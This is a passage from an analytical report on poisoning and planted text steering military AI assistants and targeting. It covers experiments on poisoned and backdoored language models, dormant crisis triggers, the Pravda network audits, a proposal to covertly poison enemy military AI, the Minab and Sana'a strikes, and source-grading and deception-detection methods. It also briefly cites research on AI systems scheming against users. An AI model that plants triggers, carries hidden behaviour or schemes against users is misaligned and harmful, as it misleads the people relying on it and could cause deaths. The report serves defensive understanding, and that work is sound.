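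Models trained on the false posts produced answers claiming arson arrests in 15 of 36 cases, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on the unrelated text. Most of these prompts never mentioned arson. The claim appeared most often in briefings (seven of nine), which is a problem for a staff that uses an assistant mainly to write briefs.

Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the planted figure, 183, and others gave 133 or 13, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of them. In a further test, the researchers paired the false wording about arrests with the correct figure, 24. The wording alone was enough to teach the story, as 58 per cent of the answers still asserted arson arrests.

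Questioning a model directly may be a poor test for poisoning, because a poisoned fact may do less harm in use than the answers suggest. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false capital cities, then had software pick a country's capital from eight cards using each model's yes-or-no answers. In direct comparisons, the models preferred the false capital between 95.8 and 100 per cent of the time, but the software picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training.

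A model could also relearn the true capitals and still fail the card task. In one version of the experiment, the researchers retrained poisoned models on the true capitals until they preferred the right answer at least 96 per cent of the time. Those models still picked the right card only 10.8 per cent of the time, below the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing. Models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4 per cent after the same retraining. This result comes from one model and three runs, and in another version, which added false statements without removing the true ones, most of the performance came back. The doses were also heavy, with the bushfire passages making up 1.76 per cent of the training tokens, about ten thousand times the share of the 250 documents in the 13-billion-weight model's training data.

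### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that republish Kremlin-friendly material in many languages and attract few human readers. Observers suspect that the material is meant for machines, and some call the practice "LLM grooming". Hershkovitz counts more than 180 sites and reports over 1,900 links to the network in 44 language editions of Wikipedia. About four fifths of the links were in the Russian and Ukrainian editions, which a military staff following the war in Ukraine would be likely to read.

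In March 2025 NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of ten chatbots. It tested each one on 15 false claims that the network had spread, putting each claim in three forms: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from somebody who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33 per cent of the 450 responses, debunked it in 48 per cent and gave no answer in 18 per cent. Fifty-six responses linked directly to articles from the network.

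In August 2025 Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues replied with *LLMs grooming or data voids?* in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They asked four chatbots a small set of questions about Russia's war. Five per cent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to a site in the network. Most of the references came in answers to questions on narrow subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered, so the researchers attributed them to gaps in genuine coverage, or data voids, rather than to successful manipulation.

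Much of the difference between 33 and 5 per cent probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard chose only claims that the network was known to push, and two thirds of its prompts were leading or malicious. Its figure estimates what happens when someone asks about such a claim, often with bad intentions, and is weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet one. The Harvard study used a small sample and can't rule out that the network publishes where coverage is thin because it expects little competition there. A gap in coverage and manipulation can therefore both contribute to the same answer.

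Neither audit separated what the models had learned in training from what they found by live search. The links to articles suggest search, since a model seldom reproduces a working address from its weights. To test for training, researchers would need to switch search off and compare models whose data predates the articles with models trained on later data. Hershkovitz writes that the operation "successfully poisons AI training data", but he supports this with the Wikipedia links and with chatbots that gave no warnings about the network. The Wikipedia links show that the material was in a place where developers collect data, but not that a model learned it.

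Later audits had broadly similar results. In August 2025 NewsGuard found that leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35 per cent of answers, up from 18 per cent a year earlier, while their refusals to answer fell from 31 per cent to none. NewsGuard linked the rise to live web search, which the chatbots had gained in the meantime. In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research organisation, reported that 18 per cent of answers to 300 questions about the war in Ukraine cited sources tied to the Russian state. Both audits covered more than the Pravda network.

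The cause matters to a staff mainly because it determines the remedy. If the material arrives through search, the staff can block the sites immediately, but if it is in the weights, the staff has to wait for its supplier to retrain the model or switch to another one. The finding about gaps in coverage is a concern in both cases, because a front-line town is usually such a gap.

### Military models and dormant triggers

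US forces now use versions of the same commercial models as the public, so text that poisoned a company's training data could reach GenAI.mil without anyone attacking the Pentagon. The companies generally don't publish that data, so neither the adversary nor the staff knows what is in it. When developers do publish their data, a staff can search it for the name of a town, but Graf and colleagues point out that publishing it also shows attackers which filters to get past.

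Hershkovitz writes, without naming any, that defence and intelligence agencies frequently train public models further for their own use, which would carry any hidden flaw in those models into classified work. An adversary can also plant material in the files used for this further training. Unit 8200 trained its model on intercepted calls and messages, and people who suspect they are being monitored can choose what to say. A large archive may offer less protection than it seems to. When Souly and colleagues poisoned the further training of a Llama model, success depended on the number of planted examples, and increasing the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

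A planted claim could also enter the training data through a staff's own reports, even though an outsider would need an insider's help to alter them. If an assistant repeated the flour claim in a summary and somebody filed that summary, the next round of training would include the claim as the staff's own knowledge. No such case is on record.

The more alarming possibility is poisoning that lies dormant until a crisis. Hershkovitz imagines triggers that never occur in peacetime, such as a prompt used only for a certain kind of mission, so routine tests would miss the flaw. Laboratory evidence supports part of this scenario. In the language-switching experiment, the models behaved normally without the trigger, even when given phrases that closely resembled it.

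A trigger may be hard to keep working for years. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch, and a staff may change models before the crisis comes, as happened with Maven. The adversary could leave the planted documents on the web to be included in each new model's training data, but each developer would then have another chance to filter them out.

Hershkovitz's primer explains well where poisoned data might enter a model, but it offers weaker evidence of how often this happens. The Israeli cyber directorate and the defence ministry's research directorate supported the project behind it. Hershkovitz writes in the summary that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but in a later chapter that attacks on the training stages remain "largely theoretical" in deployed language models. Two of the primer's four main cases are demonstrations by researchers.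 The others are Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and became publicly offensive within 16 hours, and the disputed Pravda network.

The primer is more convincing about shared sources. Analysts and models both learn from Wikipedia, so an analyst who checks a model's claim against it may find the same planted sentence and take it as confirmation.

### Whether states should poison each other's models

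Some military writers see poisoning as an opportunity. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Maj. Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that the United States should covertly corrupt the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI. The post appeared on Articles of War, the Lieber Institute's forum at West Point for opinion on the law of war.

Conti proposes Title 50 of the US Code as the legal basis, under which the president must approve a covert action and notify Congress. He thinks such operations could begin in peacetime. He would apply the law of war's principles as policy even where they aren't legally binding. Planners would choose only systems with a military purpose, such as reconnaissance or targeting, and design triggers that work only in clearly defined military situations. He claims only that corrupted data "may statistically increase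 the likelihood of misidentification". He also counts lost confidence as a gain, since an enemy that distrusts its software may return to slower human methods.

Conti concedes that the enemy might keep using a damaged system and blame the United States if the system killed civilians. He also concedes that poisoning could erode trust in AI everywhere, and that American forces are vulnerable to it because they rely on open-source, commercial and foreign data. He considers protecting American troops worth these risks.

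His examples mostly concern software that recognises vehicles or terrain, where a planner might plant data in a single military dataset. The proposal fits language models badly. A false claim seeded across the public web could enter any model trained on those pages, including ones that civilians, allies and the Pentagon use, so the planner could not follow the principle of choosing only military systems. The planner would also struggle to keep a misidentification harmless, since a model that mistakes one building for another may cause a missile to hit the wrong one.

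Conti's preferred method, which partly avoids the first problem, is to use a person, ideally an engineer inside the enemy's AI programme. He thinks this is the surest method, but also the hardest and riskiest. It would be closer to sabotage by a recruited agent than to planting text for the enemy to collect.

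## How a steered summary could become a target nomination

Planted text is most dangerous when it changes what a force attacks. In false incrimination, an adversary plants material that makes a civilian site look military so that the force will bomb it. An example would be a post claiming that soldiers are storing ammunition in the bakery two streets away from the cold store. In false protection, the adversary plants material that makes a military site look civilian so that the force will spare it. The claim that the lorries at the cold store carry flour would be an example. False protection is a form of denial because it hides the site's true use.

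### What each deception costs

If the force bombs the bakery, it kills people there and leaves the real depot intact. It also uses up a missile and some of its planners' time, and it has to explain the deaths while the adversary circulates pictures of them. Some armies holding the town would refuse to get civilians in their own territory killed for these gains, but a rival militia or a neighbour with a grudge might not. Armies that rely on informers have long had trouble with people who denounce a personal enemy as a fighter, and a social network lets the informer stay anonymous.

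False protection harms the force later and less visibly. Ammunition from the cold store reaches the guns at the front, and nobody connects the casualties there with the planted post about flour. The town's residents escape a strike for the moment but still live beside a depot that the force may later find. If it does, it will have less reason to believe the next claim that a building is a clinic, so the deception also endangers people in real clinics.

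Text that incriminates the bakery has to survive every stage between collection and the commander's approval, whereas text that protects the cold store only has to keep one true report from getting through. But the force has other ways to find the depot. Suppose, with invented figures, that posts, satellite images and intercepted calls each have a 40 per cent chance of leading to a nomination within a month, independently of one another. The depot's chance of escaping all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. If planted posts cut the chance of a nomination from posts to 10 per cent, the depot's chance of escaping rises to 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 32 per cent.

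That is a modest gain. The adversary would do better if his claim reached the no-strike list, a force's record of schools and other buildings it must not attack, because an entry there would block a nomination from any source. A competent staff would probably want more evidence than a web page before adding a building to the list.

### Where a summary enters the targeting process

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) relays a description of the US targeting process by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. A commander asks for options, and an intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets along with the no-strike list. A weaponeer then matches targets to munitions, and a lawyer advises on the consequences of various strikes. Planners turn the database into a war plan, from which the operations staff writes orders for units. A steered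 summary would matter most while the directorate is building the database, since the people at later stages work mainly from its entries and have little reason to look up the original posts.

According to Defense One, the Maven targeting system generates targets by cross-referencing open and classified sources. The open sources "might include social media" with hints about where enemy forces are, though this seems to be an informed guess. Defense One also expects open sources to become more valuable once a war has begun.

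Capt. Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that AI helped with the initial screening of incoming data in operations against Iran, freeing analysts to do verification (Manson, 2026, *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*). This division of labour gives analysts a chance to catch the false claim about the bakery, but almost no chance to notice a true report about the cold store that the software ranked too low.

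The influence of planted posts also depends on the kind of target. A force chooses deliberate targets in advance, from lists compiled over years, and finds others during the fighting. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), AI in the Iran campaign was mostly designed to help with unknown or moving targets. Planted posts would probably have more influence on the choice of these targets, because a new lorry park, for example, has no file to compare the posts with. A fixed site usually has a detailed file, but it helps expose false posts only if it is accurate.

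Vetting, the check on the intelligence behind a nomination, is the obvious place to catch a planted claim. But vetting is optional under US doctrine, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Commanders who find targets during the fighting have less time and might find it easier to skip.

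### The quarry outside Sana'a

In early April 2025, during a US bombing campaign against the Houthis, the armed movement that controls Yemen's capital, an anonymous amateur analyst on X published the coordinates of what she took to be an underground Houthi base. She had misread satellite images of a quarry. On 28 April a strike hit the coordinates and reportedly killed eight civilians in their homes. Drop Site News' *Pentagon May Have Drawn on Anonymous Social Media Accounts* describes the episode. The analyst apologised publicly and gave 500 euros to charity, though she said she was fairly certain that Central Command did not take targeting data from Twitter.

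Central Command denied that it had chosen the site as a target from Twitter posts. 404 Media's *U.S. Denies Picking Bombing Targets From Random Twitter Accounts* reports that a defence official said the military does not select targets from such posts, and declined to say whether the United States had bombed the site.

Drop Site News gives two reasons for suspicion. The Pentagon has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on data-analysis programs that include material scraped from social media. Military specialists also knew the account, and a journal published at West Point had cited the "ever-resourceful analyst" a year earlier. But Drop Site News concedes that the match may be a coincidence. The campaign had struck more than 800 targets and many amateurs were mapping the same country, so a few matches would be likely by chance. Official analysts might also have looked at similar images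 and made the same mistake without reading her post.

Nobody has produced evidence that anyone planted the claim or that a language model handled it. It seems to have been an honest error. Still, two details show how easily such an error could gain credibility before reaching a military staff. The analyst had marked the site as only "possible" in her private notes, but the public post omitted that caution, so an assistant reading the post could not have known about it. She had also relied partly on a second account, whose owner is hostile to the Houthis and claimed to have found a missile launcher at the quarry. A program collecting both accounts would have two reports of a base there, although one had drawn on the other.

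### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The fullest account, a Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times titled *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* gives at least 165, Military Times at least 168 and Defense One 175. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers, 182 in all, according to a CNN report cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Some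 counts may leave out teachers and parents, which would explain part of the difference.

The school building had once stood inside a naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the school and the compound, the watchtowers came down and the school gained its own entrances. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of the base. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the main target database. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated that database, which dates from the 1980s and whose replacement is years behind schedule.

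Before the war the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and more than 1,000 targets were to be hit in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut Central Command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. Such reviews weren't compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts.

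Accounts of the warnings differ. The officials said some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to flag stale information, although it isn't clear why. Palantir says that identifying deficiencies in the intelligence is not its responsibility and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did alert staff to re-verify old intelligence, but that people ignored the alerts for "expediency". The two groups of sources may be describing different systems or different staff. Nearly all of them are anonymous, and the Pentagon had not published its inquiry as of 23 October 2026.

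The false claim behind the strike came from the force's own files, so the strike shows nothing about how a planted post gets into a summary. But it is strong evidence of what happens to a false claim later in the process. According to The New Indian Express, relaying Bloomberg, intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target, and confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. They were all working from the same record. Just Security says Maven may have passed on the old label with a "false aura of analytical confidence", depending on how the system used the database.

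Neither strike is a confirmed case of planted text steering a military assistant. Even the force involved might not recognise a real case. If it bombed the wrong building, investigators would look first for an outdated record or a bad coordinate, and they would need logs of what the model had read to find anything else. Any such logs would be classified. In the Minab inquiry, one source said officials had known the cause of the mistake "within days", but the public still had no official report almost eight months later. The lack of publicly reported cases is therefore weak evidence that planted text has never affected a strike.

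### Whether public sources would have saved the school

Much of the dispute about Minab concerns an online check that nobody seems to have made. Military Times, citing a Reuters investigation, reports that the school had a website and was active on social media. Albergotti argues that an internet search could have prevented the strike, and notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Some targeting experts want software to compare every target with services such as Google Maps and send mismatches to a person.

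The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. The command also added more open-source intelligence to give analysts a clearer picture of civilian activity around possible targets. A Russian account, 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, also mentions new open sources for tracking civilians, but both accounts derive from Bloomberg and so count as one report. According to The Yeshiva World, Maven still can't correct the authoritative databases, and commanders still decide whether to strike.

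For a school like the one in Minab, the case for such checks is strong. The public evidence was years old and came in several forms, and there was no sign that anyone had faked it. But once an adversary knows that listing a site as a school can delay a strike, it has a reason to fake such listings, and a website and a map entry cost almost nothing.

Invented figures can illustrate how much value the check could lose. Suppose that one building in twenty on a target list is a school, and that 80 per cent of schools have a public listing. If 1 per cent of military sites are wrongly listed as schools, the likelihood ratio of a listing is 80 / 1 = 80. A listing then raises the odds that a building is a school from 1:19 to 80:19, a probability of 81 per cent. If the enemy lists 40 per cent of its military sites as schools, the ratio falls to 80 / 40 = 2, and a listing raises the probability from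 5 per cent to about 10.

Even a one-in-ten chance of bombing a school is far too high to ignore, so the listing should still lead someone to check recent pictures. In Minab, those pictures would have shown painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. An adversary can fake these features too, but that takes paint and workmen, and someone may photograph the work.

The adversary can also overload the reviewers. If the check flags 20 targets out of 1,000, one reviewer spending ten minutes on each will finish in three hours and twenty minutes. If false listings raise the number to 300, the work will take 50 hours, and a commander who wants the strikes tomorrow will be tempted to switch the check off.

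One possible rule would let public text pause a nomination but never start one. This would have helped in Minab, and it matches what the defence official said about posts on X. An adversary could easily exploit the rule to protect a site with false posts, but only until somebody looks at the site. The rule is also harder to apply than it sounds, because an assistant that reads posts for signs of civilians will also find posts saying that the civilians have left. Such a post names no target, but if it is false, it makes a strike on an already nominated building look safer, and so works as false incrimination.

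### The arithmetic of a chain

A planted claim that the bakery holds ammunition has to pass through several steps before a commander sees the nomination. The percentages in the table are invented, since no force has published real ones. Each is the chance that a step goes as the adversary wants, given that all the earlier steps did.

| Step | Chance at this step | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
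| The staff collects the post | 50% | 50% |
| The search returns it for an officer's question | 40% | 20% |
| The summary repeats the claim | 60% | 12% |
| An analyst nominates the bakery | 30% | 3.6% |
| Vetting passes the nomination | 20% | 0.72% |

A single post has about a 0.7 per cent chance of producing a vetted nomination. If the adversary makes 200 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9928^200, or about 24 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 76 per cent.

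The 20 per cent for vetting assumes that the vetting officer has evidence of her own, such as a fresh drone image or a source inside the town. If she searches the same posts through the same assistant, she will probably find what the analyst found. If she then passes 80 per cent of such nominations, the chance per attempt rises to 2.9 per cent, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts rises to more than 99 per cent. Without vetting, the chance per attempt is 3.6 per cent, so vetting based on the same posts is only slightly better than none. In Minab, successive reviews gave much less protection than their number suggests, because each reviewer started from the same entry.

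The attempts are also unlikely to be independent, which mostly works against the adversary. A staff normally makes one decision about whether to collect from a particular social network, and it applies to every post there. If the 50 per cent at the first step describes that decision, there is an even chance that all 200 posts fail together. If the staff does collect from the network, each post has a 1.44 per cent chance of success, and at least one succeeds about 94 per cent of the time. The overall chance of at least one success is about 47 per cent, compared with 76 per cent if the attempts were independent. In the extreme case where all 200 posts succeed or fail together at every step, it is 0.7 per cent, the same as for one post.

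The 76 per cent figure is therefore best read as the result of one convenient assumption. The real chance could be far lower, or it could be higher if vetting is weak or several planted accounts pass for independent witnesses at the third and fourth steps.

Because the probabilities of the steps multiply, a force gains as much by reducing vetting errors from 80 to 20 per cent as by making the model repeat planted claims a quarter as often. Reducing vetting errors may well be easier, because the force chooses what its vetting officers look at. It could measure their performance by adding invented nominations to the queue, some supported by evidence that looks planted, and counting how many get through. A commander could run this test without knowing how the model works, but would have to protect the people and places named in the invented nominations from a real strike.

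Imagery is the natural second source because someone with a social-media account can't alter it, but it can be misread. According to Military Times, Pentagon data from 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in bad weather and other poor conditions, while human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time. An image may also show lorries outside a bakery without revealing what they carry.

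### Ruses, perfidy and the duty to verify

Deceiving an enemy is mostly lawful. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation, so long as they break no other rule. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting the enemy to believe that the law protects someone or something, intending to betray that belief. Pretending to be a civilian is one of the treaty's examples. The United States isn't a party to the protocol, but Just Security notes that its main provisions on targeting are widely recognised as customary law, which binds all states.

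The flour post falsely presents a building as civilian, but that alone probably isn't perfidy, because nobody is killed as a result of trusting it. It would become perfidy if soldiers inside the cold store used the pretence to ambush a patrol that approached without precautions. The army using the store has a separate duty to keep military objects away from densely populated areas as far as is feasible.

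False incrimination isn't perfidy in the treaty's sense either, because it leads the enemy to withdraw protection rather than grant it. It would still be hard to defend as a ruse. The protocol requires an army to take constant care to spare civilians in military operations, and an army that planted the bakery post hoping the enemy would kill civilians there would be doing the opposite. The protocol has no express rule on whether tricking an enemy into an attack counts as carrying out the attack.

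The enemy's misconduct doesn't cancel the misled force's own duties. Anyone who plans an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. When in doubt about a building that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a school, the attacker must presume that it is civilian. A deceiver can exploit this presumption by creating doubt, but the duty to verify limits his gain, because a force that can take a fresh look at the building doesn't have to stay in doubt.

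What is feasible depends on the time, information and equipment available. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), an essay by the legal researcher Natali Gbele, argues that a commander who uses an AI system to support targeting must verify the reliability of the system as well as the target. She notes that the treaty's official commentary already requires commanders to assess the reliability of information from intelligence services. The same reasoning would apply to sources that a commander's staff knows an enemy can write to. A commander would struggle to argue that they had done "everything feasible" if the main ground for an attack was a claim from an open social network that a drone could have checked within the hour.

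The law makes commanders responsible but sets no explicit limits on where AI may be used in choosing targets, according to Lyngaas (2026) in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI makes no lethal ones. His statement covers who decides, but not how a decision-maker should treat a summary whose sources she hasn't seen.

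Lawyers disagree about how serious the failure in Minab was. The UN mission found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, that this "went beyond negligence", and that there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. Just Security, writing before that finding, thought a war-crimes prosecution unlikely because nobody in the chain appeared to have known the building was a school. It thought a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law was more realistic.

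Deliberate planting would make criminal intent by the attacking commander even harder to show, since someone had worked to mislead her. The United States also holds that an attack complies with the law if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believes the target is lawful. A commander who read in a one-page brief that local sources reported ammunition at a bakery might well believe it in good faith. Whether her belief was reasonable would depend partly on whether anyone had told her that the local sources were one anonymous account.

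## Tracing sources and detecting planted evidence

A resident of the town and an enemy soldier posing as one could post the same sentence about flour arriving at the cold store, and no analyst or program could tell the two posts apart by their wording. To detect planted evidence, a staff has to look at where a post came from, when it appeared, who gains if the staff believes it, and whether it matches reports from other channels.

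Software that screens text for fakes will miss the most convincing ones. Hershkovitz similarly writes that tools for screening training data struggle when the planted samples look valid. Planted text can also be true. In a history of American work against foreign deception, the CIA counts "true but tailored information" in open sources, including social media, as deception. The enemy could send two real loads of flour to the cold store at noon, let residents post accurate reports and photographs of them, and bring the ammunition at night.

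### Grading the source and the report

NATO forces grade a report with a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of its content. This system is also known as the Admiralty Code. Pangea Research's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System* gives the example of B2, which means the source has a strong record and the report fits other reporting, but nobody has independently confirmed it. The letter definitions below follow a US Army manual reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Intelligence source and information reliability*. The definitions of 4, 5 and 6 come from grading instructions that Valentina Dragos submitted to a research working group.

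| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable, with a history of complete reliability | 1 | Confirmed by independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable, with minor doubts | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable, with doubts | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable, with significant doubts | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with earlier reports or the target's usual behaviour |
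| E | Unreliable, with a history of invalid information | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts markedly with that behaviour |
| F | Reliability unknown | 6 | Truth cannot be judged, because there is nothing to compare it with |

If both flour posts come from new accounts and nobody has reported on the cold store before, both get F6. That grade is correct, but it doesn't help the officer choose between them.

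The numbers mostly measure how well a report fits what the staff already believes. They work badly when those beliefs are out of date or the enemy has influenced them. An accurate report that the building in Minab had become a school would have contradicted the target database, so under this wording it could have received a 5, while a planted post that matched the staff's suspicions could receive a 2.

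An adversary can also earn a good reliability letter. An account that posts accurately about power cuts and bread prices for a year builds a record that makes a single later lie more believable. British intelligence did this in the Second World War with its double agents, who sent Germany true but harmless reports to make the false ones credible. The letter reflects a source's average accuracy, but the officer needs to know how the source behaves when a lie would help the adversary.

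Dragos' text requires officers to judge the source and the information independently. In experiments since the 1960s, officers' two ratings have tended to correlate. Software could help keep the ratings independent. An ordinary program can calculate the source's letter rating from how often an account's past claims proved right, and a model can suggest the information's number rating by finding earlier reports that agree or conflict. The model shouldn't choose the letter from the text itself, because an adversary can fake the official names and follower counts that sway models.

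### American sourcing rules

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets rules for how analysts cite evidence. Its *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Intelligence Community Directive 206) requires a numbered reference wherever a judgement depends on a source, including a tweet. The reference should lead to the "most original source" that presents the information in a usable form. Analysts also describe factors that affect a source's quality, which can include its age, access, motives, bias and possible denial and deception. ODNI strongly encourages them to add a statement about the sources as a whole, including which ones meaningfully corroborate each other.

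The assistant's statement that "local sources" reported activity at a depot would not meet this standard. An analyst who followed the directive would cite the resident's first post and note that the other four copied it. She would probably add that nobody had identified who ran the account, and that "depot" was a machine translation of "cold store".

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), or Directive 203, requires analysts reasoning from those sources to separate information from their own assumptions and judgements, weigh plausible alternatives, and use fixed terms for probability, in which "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent. A report on the cold store would state that the post described lorries unloading, and separately that the analyst infers they carry ammunition.

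*A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a Defense Intelligence Agency training text, teaches analysts to check the source and the information separately, because an excellent source may knowingly pass on a third- or fourth-hand story. For open sources, analysts learn to ask who translated the text, whether the translator understands slang, and what the author's purpose and record are. The primer also warns of circular reporting, in which a claim comes back through another channel and looks like confirmation. When a model has translated, selected and condensed open-source posts, an analyst can answer few of these questions from the summary alone.

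Tracing sources and detecting planted evidence both depend on provenance, the record of where an item came from and who handled it. Staff have to capture it when they collect the item, because they cannot examine an account after the platform has deleted it. ODNI requires agencies to keep a record of changeable sources, such as web postings, for at least a year. In 2025, according to ExecutiveGov, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommended that organisations verify the provenance of AI data as they collect it. Recording provenance means storing the original text with its translation, the account, the time, the address and any photograph, and keeping all of it attached when the item moves to a classified network.

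*Scheming in the wild* (2026) used public posts to find incidents in which AI systems had schemed against their users. The researchers scored incidents conservatively, filtered out memes and promotional material, and required a transcript, but they still couldn't exclude fakes. They recommend giving priority to evidence that others can verify, such as a link to the conversation itself. A resident who reports seeing lorries has no such link. She could send a photograph with a digital signature proving that it hasn't been altered since she took it, but the signature wouldn't prove that the soldiers hadn't staged the scene.

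The directives also leave gaps that affect targeting. When a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation makes full sourcing impractical, ODNI allows an agency to release the product first and reissue it with its sources up to 30 days later. A commander could therefore order a strike on the bakery and receive the sources four weeks later. Directive 206 applies only to the types of product that agencies have designated, so it may not cover a one-page brief that an operations officer requests from an assistant.

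In December 2024 ODNI issued a further standard for open-source and commercial data. Federal News Network reports that the standard includes instructions for citing AI-generated material and describing whether a source is credible, and that it calls on agencies to minimise the sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data. Earlier that year ODNI had adopted a strategy to make open sources a "first resort" for analysts, which is compatible with the new standard only if someone evaluates the data.

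### Checklists for deception

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who studied how analysts go wrong, observed that good deception is almost undetectable and that people who expect deception tend to find it everywhere. The Mind Collection's blog post *Deception Detection* recounts his view and credits the former intelligence analyst Randy Pherson with four checklists meant to help analysts avoid both missing deception and seeing it where there is none. IrregularChat Wiki's *Structured Analytic Techniques (SATs)* traces two of the checklists to a 2021 book by Pherson and Heuer.

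An analyst first checks a post for warning signs and runs the checklists only if she finds some. Warning signs include a source with a record of deception, suspicious timing, high stakes, a decision that depends on a single item, and a way for the deceiver to see whether the post worked. The flour post has at least two of these. A strike may depend on it, and the enemy will see whether shells land on the cold store.

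| Checklist | Questions about the flour post | Where a model can help | Where it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive, opportunity and means | Who gains if the staff believes it? Could they post it, and at what cost and risk? | Listing who would gain from each explanation | Learning what the enemy actually intends |
| Past opposition practices | Has this enemy disguised depots as food stores before? | Searching years of reports for similar cases | Finding deceptions that nobody ever discovered |
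| Manipulability of sources | Does the writer have access to the store? Could the enemy control the account? | Comparing the account's age, posting times and earlier claims, if the staff has stored them | Establishing who is holding the phone |
| Evaluation of evidence | Do other sources agree? Is something missing that ought to be there? | Finding conflicts between reports and suggesting what evidence to expect | Looking inside the cold store |

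*Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (2015) proposed software that would work out which explanation would help the enemy most if friendly forces accepted it, and treat that explanation with suspicion. But the enemy gains whenever a staff believes that a building he uses, or might use, is civilian. The test would therefore flag nearly all posts calling a building in the town civilian, though most of them are probably true. It is more useful for choosing which claims to check than for deciding which are false.

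The evidence checklist has a similar difficulty, because a perfect deception is consistent with everything the analyst sees. Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses partly solves this. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, including deception, and looks for evidence that conflicts with each. She can test for deception once she writes down what the enemy would have to hide. If the flour is a cover for ammunition, lorries should also arrive at night, and some should leave for the front. *Midway Revisited*, by Stech and Elsaesser, describes a prototype that combines such a process with semi-automated tools. A model could fill in much of the table of explanations and evidence, though the analyst would have to check that it hadn't omitted the explanation the enemy least wants considered.

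An enemy can also plan around the checklists. *Analytic Abduction* (2026) describes adversaries who anticipate the analyst's method and shape what she can observe. One technique is mimicry, or copying someone else's habits. A militia that wanted a clinic bombed could publish clumsy posts defending it in the style of the army's known fakes, so that the staff stopped believing genuine reports about it. Another technique is to make the evidence ambiguous, so that a careful analyst suspends judgement for as long as the enemy needs.

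Automated detection of manipulation is at an early stage. In *Inside Deception*, Masters, Sarkadi and colleagues (2026) asked specialists in fields from cybersecurity to marketing to examine 21 factors that help to deceive people. The participants chose to work on two, repetition through several channels and pressure from urgency or scarcity. Software can count repetitions and recognise urgent language, but honest residents under shelling also repeat each other's warnings and write urgently.

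### Grouping copies and tracing claims

Software can follow a post's trail much faster than an analyst can. To group reports by common origin, it cuts each post into short overlapping runs of words and measures how many runs two posts share. A common measure is the Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The similarity of two posts is the number of three-word runs that appear in both, divided by the number of distinct runs in the two together. "Lorries unloading at the old cold store since Tuesday" has nine words and therefore seven three-word runs. A copy that changes Tuesday to Monday shares six of them, and the pair has eight distinct runs, so the similarity is 6 / 8 = 0.75. A program with a threshold of 0.5 would group the two, mark the earlier as the likely origin, and give the assistant one entry instead of two.

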